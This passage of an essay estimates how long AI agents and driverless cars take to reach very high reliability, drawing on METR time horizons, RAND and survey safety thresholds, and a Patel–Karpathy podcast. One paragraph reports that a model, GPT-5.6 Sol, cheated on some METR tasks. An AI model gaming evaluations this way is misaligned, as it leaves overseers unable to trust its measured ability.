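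No current set of tasks can show which of these columns is most accurate. For Opus 4.5 to succeed 99 percent of the time, tasks could last at most about four minutes with a constant hazard, 46 seconds with METR's curve and 22 seconds with the Weibull. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99 percent success at a single task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure. METR has 228 tasks in all, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

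METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew at nearly the same rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204 days. If horizons at higher success rates also grow at this rate, their lag behind the 50 percent horizon will stay the same as models improve. But both trends come from the same fitted curves, which contain little information about rare failures.

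Reliability may also have a limit that longer horizons don't remove. Hamilton (2026), whose Weibull fits changed Ord's mind, objects that METR's curve implies that errors vanish on short enough tasks, while even the best real systems have some background rate of random error. METR tried a version of its curve capped at 99.5 percent. If an agent has such a ceiling, it can't reach 99.9 percent on even the shortest tasks, and the lag in the bottom row of the table is meaningless. The agent could reach 99.9 percent only if its background error rate fell. Rabanser and colleagues found slow gains in reliability, which is some reason for concern about this.

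The definition of success can matter more than the success rate required. Metavert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the two figures equals 18 months of progress, more than the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons for any model in the table.

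### A later passage or a longer one?

Suppose a weak worker can handle one-hour tasks and an expert can handle eight-hour tasks. The expert is three doublings ahead, so an AI whose time horizon doubles every four months takes a year to go from the weak worker's level to the expert's. If horizons at all success rates double equally fast, this passage takes a year whether the required success rate is 50 percent or 99 percent. Requiring 99 percent makes it start and end two to three years later.

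The passage is longer if measured from the first demonstration. Going from completing one-hour tasks half the time to completing eight-hour tasks 99 percent of the time takes an agent three years with a constant hazard and a little over four with the Weibull. The public usually sees this longer passage, because people hear about a system when it first does something impressive and can rely on it only years later. Karpathy's account of driving similarly runs from the 2014 ride to a mass-market service.

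The passage through human skill would itself take longer if the 99 percent horizon grew more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. If the 99 percent horizon doubled only every eight months, going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks would take two years, and the lag behind the 50 percent horizon would keep growing.

### The time needed to prove it

Reaching a failure rate isn't enough if a buyer or regulator wants evidence. By the rule of three, a fleet that covers M miles a year needs

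3/(f* × M)

years without a failure to show that its rate is no higher than f*. Each additional nine adds T years to the time needed to reach the rate, but multiplies the time needed to prove it by ten. At 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace, showing that the death rate is no higher than people's takes about 1.4 years without a death. Showing that it is ten times lower takes 14 years. A fleet ten times as large does both in a tenth of the time.

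Reliability is easier to prove if the fleet keeps growing. While a fleet grows tenfold every three years, proving each additional nine takes only about three more years.

When the aim is to show that a car is safer than human drivers, shortening one of the two delays lengthens the other. A car that only has to be slightly safer reaches its target early, but detecting the difference takes an enormous number of miles. The table is based on three assumptions: each nine takes two years, cars stop improving once the test begins, and the test is designed to give them about an 80 percent chance of passing.

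| Deaths per mile, compared with people | Wait after matching people | Proof at 200 million miles a year | Proof at 2 billion miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer | 0.2 years | 55 years | 5.5 years |
| 50% fewer | 0.6 years | 8.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 90% fewer | 2 years | 2.2 years | 0.2 years |

With the smaller fleet, the company finishes soonest if it waits for a tenfold improvement. That takes 4.2 years in total, compared with more than nine for a car that halves deaths. With the larger fleet, aiming to halve deaths is quicker and takes about a year and a half. A demanding standard can therefore save time when test miles are scarce.

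### Choosing the threshold

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, examined what happens if driverless cars must meet too high a safety standard before people may use them. It compared releasing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the long run, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

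If each nine takes two years, driverless cars would need about 1.9 years to go from 10 to 90 percent safer than human drivers, which is just under one nine. Suppose they could take over a tenth of American driving immediately. Human drivers would have about 7,000 deaths on those miles in 1.9 years. Cars that started out 10 percent safer and kept improving at the same pace would have about 2,500, so waiting until they were 90 percent safer would mean about 4,400 more deaths. Early release can save lives even if the cars are far from perfect, because they only have to be safer than the human drivers they replace.

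The calculation leaves out the public's reaction to the early deaths. If those 2,500 deaths led to a ban that lasted about 15 months beyond the date when the safer cars would have come out, the ban would cancel the gain. Cruise's withdrawal after a single accident suggests that such a reaction is quite possible. The calculation also assumes that regulators can recognize a car that is 10 percent safer. By RAND's own formula, showing this by counting deaths would take about 51 billion test miles, or around 250 years at Waymo's pace, so regulators applying a 10 percent rule would in practice have to trust much weaker evidence.

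Surveys suggest that people want self-driving vehicles to be much more than 10 percent safer than human-driven ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from each kind of vehicle. Respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half hoped for a traffic risk one hundredth of the current level.

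In nines, those demands are 0.6 to 0.7 and 2. At two years per nine, meeting the first takes about 1.3 years after the cars match human drivers, and meeting the second takes four. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, a little more than fivefold, would already meet the first, though the survey wasn't about injury crashes on Waymo's streets. People's answers may also change once they can see and try the cars.

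### Where the human range ends

"Expert" performance is a hard threshold to define for driving, because nobody can identify the experts from their records. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about four reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has a crash about once every 25 years, and has a 13 percent chance of going 50 years without one. A spotless lifetime record is therefore weak evidence of unusual skill. A driver ten times as safe as average would have one such crash about every 250 years.

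The IIHS puts the fatal crash rate per mile of drivers aged 16 to 19 at nearly three times that of drivers aged 20 and over, a difference of about half a nine. At two years per nine, a car would take about three years to get from one death per million miles to the teenagers' level, and another year to reach the older drivers' level. Even bad human drivers have many nines of reliability per mile, so a driving system could spend longer below the human range than within it. Nobody knows how far the range extends at the top, but if the safest tenth of drivers were ten times as safe as average, passing them would take another two years after reaching the average.

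Even the most reliable people do much worse on ordinary office and software tasks than on safety-critical ones. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 trivial tasks, which is 2 to 2.3 nines of reliability. Requiring 99.9 percent success from an AI on such tasks would therefore hold it to a higher standard than one unaided person meets. Organizations do better by having people check each other's work, and an AI's work can be checked the same way.

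People are also far less reliable on long tasks. METR's human testers failed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. They had little background in the particular task, so they were probably less reliable than people doing their usual jobs, but the agents had little background too. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has surpassed those testers, but anyone who wants 99 percent success on the same tasks may still have to wait two or three years.

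### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that driving is a good guide to the rest of AI. He argued that general models already have much of the perception and common sense that driving teams had to build. If so, the starting failure rate f0 in the waiting-time formula is lower, and each tenfold reduction in it shortens the wait by T years.

Karpathy agreed in part. He said a single-purpose system may even be harder to build, since it doesn't come as a by-product of training something general at scale. But he pointed out that driving is one job among thousands. He thought software engineering as a whole has far more surface area, and so more places for rare failures.

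Patel also argued that driving software faces limits that software for office work doesn't. A car has to respond instantly, so its model has to be small; he guessed tens of millions of parameters. A model that drafts contracts can be much larger and slower. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but he expected speed to matter for office work too once a huge number of people use these models, because computing power is limited.

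The other big difference is the cost of expanding, because a robotaxi company has to build a car for each addition to its fleet, while a software company only has to run another copy of the model. Karpathy agreed, and called bits "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He added that Waymo had so few cars mainly because they weren't yet economical. He also said that remote workers still help the cars, so "we haven't actually removed the person," only moved them out of sight.

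Cheap copies let a reliable system spread quickly. They don't make a system more reliable, but they do shorten the testing needed to show that it is. A thousand copies that each complete three tasks a day could finish in one day the 3,000 tasks needed to show three nines. Someone still has to check the results, though. If each check takes a person an hour, three nines take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, and four nines take 15 years. The 3,000 tasks also have to be different from each other, because the copies share their mistakes.

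Karpathy ended by saying that law, insurance and public hostility also delayed driverless cars. People have disabled Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and he expects office software to meet similar resistance. These delays add to the time spent reaching the required reliability, and neither faster training nor cheaper copies would obviously shorten them.

Karpathy expects agents to need about a decade to become useful in the way an employee is, though he says this is mostly intuition from 15 years in the field. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that such obstacles can slow things down, but argues that ten years "is still not that much time" and that a gradual transition ends up in the same place. He is right under the formula as long as the failure rate keeps falling, because a strict threshold then only adds years. The threshold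 would matter much more if the failure rate stopped falling before reaching it.

### Automating the cheap mistakes first

Karpathy himself exempts many jobs from driving's long march. The break-even failure rate, s/L for a saving s per task and a loss L per failure, puts a date on this. The wait is

T × log10(f0 × L/s)

Suppose a system fails one time in ten, and its failure rate falls tenfold every two years. It is ready now for a task on which a failure costs ten times what automation saves. The wait is four years if a failure costs 1,000 times the saving, and 12 years if it costs 10 million times the saving. The same system can therefore take over some tasks more than a decade before others that it does equally well.

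Making mistakes reversible has the same effect as making the system more reliable. Suppose an agent that edits a company's files could destroy 40 hours of work. If a backup reduces the loss to the ten minutes needed to restore the files, L falls 240-fold. That is equivalent to adding 2.4 nines of reliability, or nearly five years of waiting. A backup helps only if somebody notices the mistake while the backup still exists, and it does nothing for a leaked Social Security number.

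An average success rate can also obscure the tasks an agent already does reliably. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could recognize the first third in advance could hand those tasks over immediately, even though the agent's average was close to 50 percent. This would be reasonable only where failures do little harm, because a perfect score on a handful of runs, METR's usual number per task, is compatible with a failure rate of about 40 percent.

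Most jobs include some tasks where mistakes are minor and others where they are serious. An agent might prepare a company's accounts but leave the payments to a person, who would work fewer hours but still be needed. If a tenth of a job's hours go to tasks where a mistake is too serious to risk, automating the rest removes 90 percent of the labor, provided the person doesn't have to redo the agent's work to check it.
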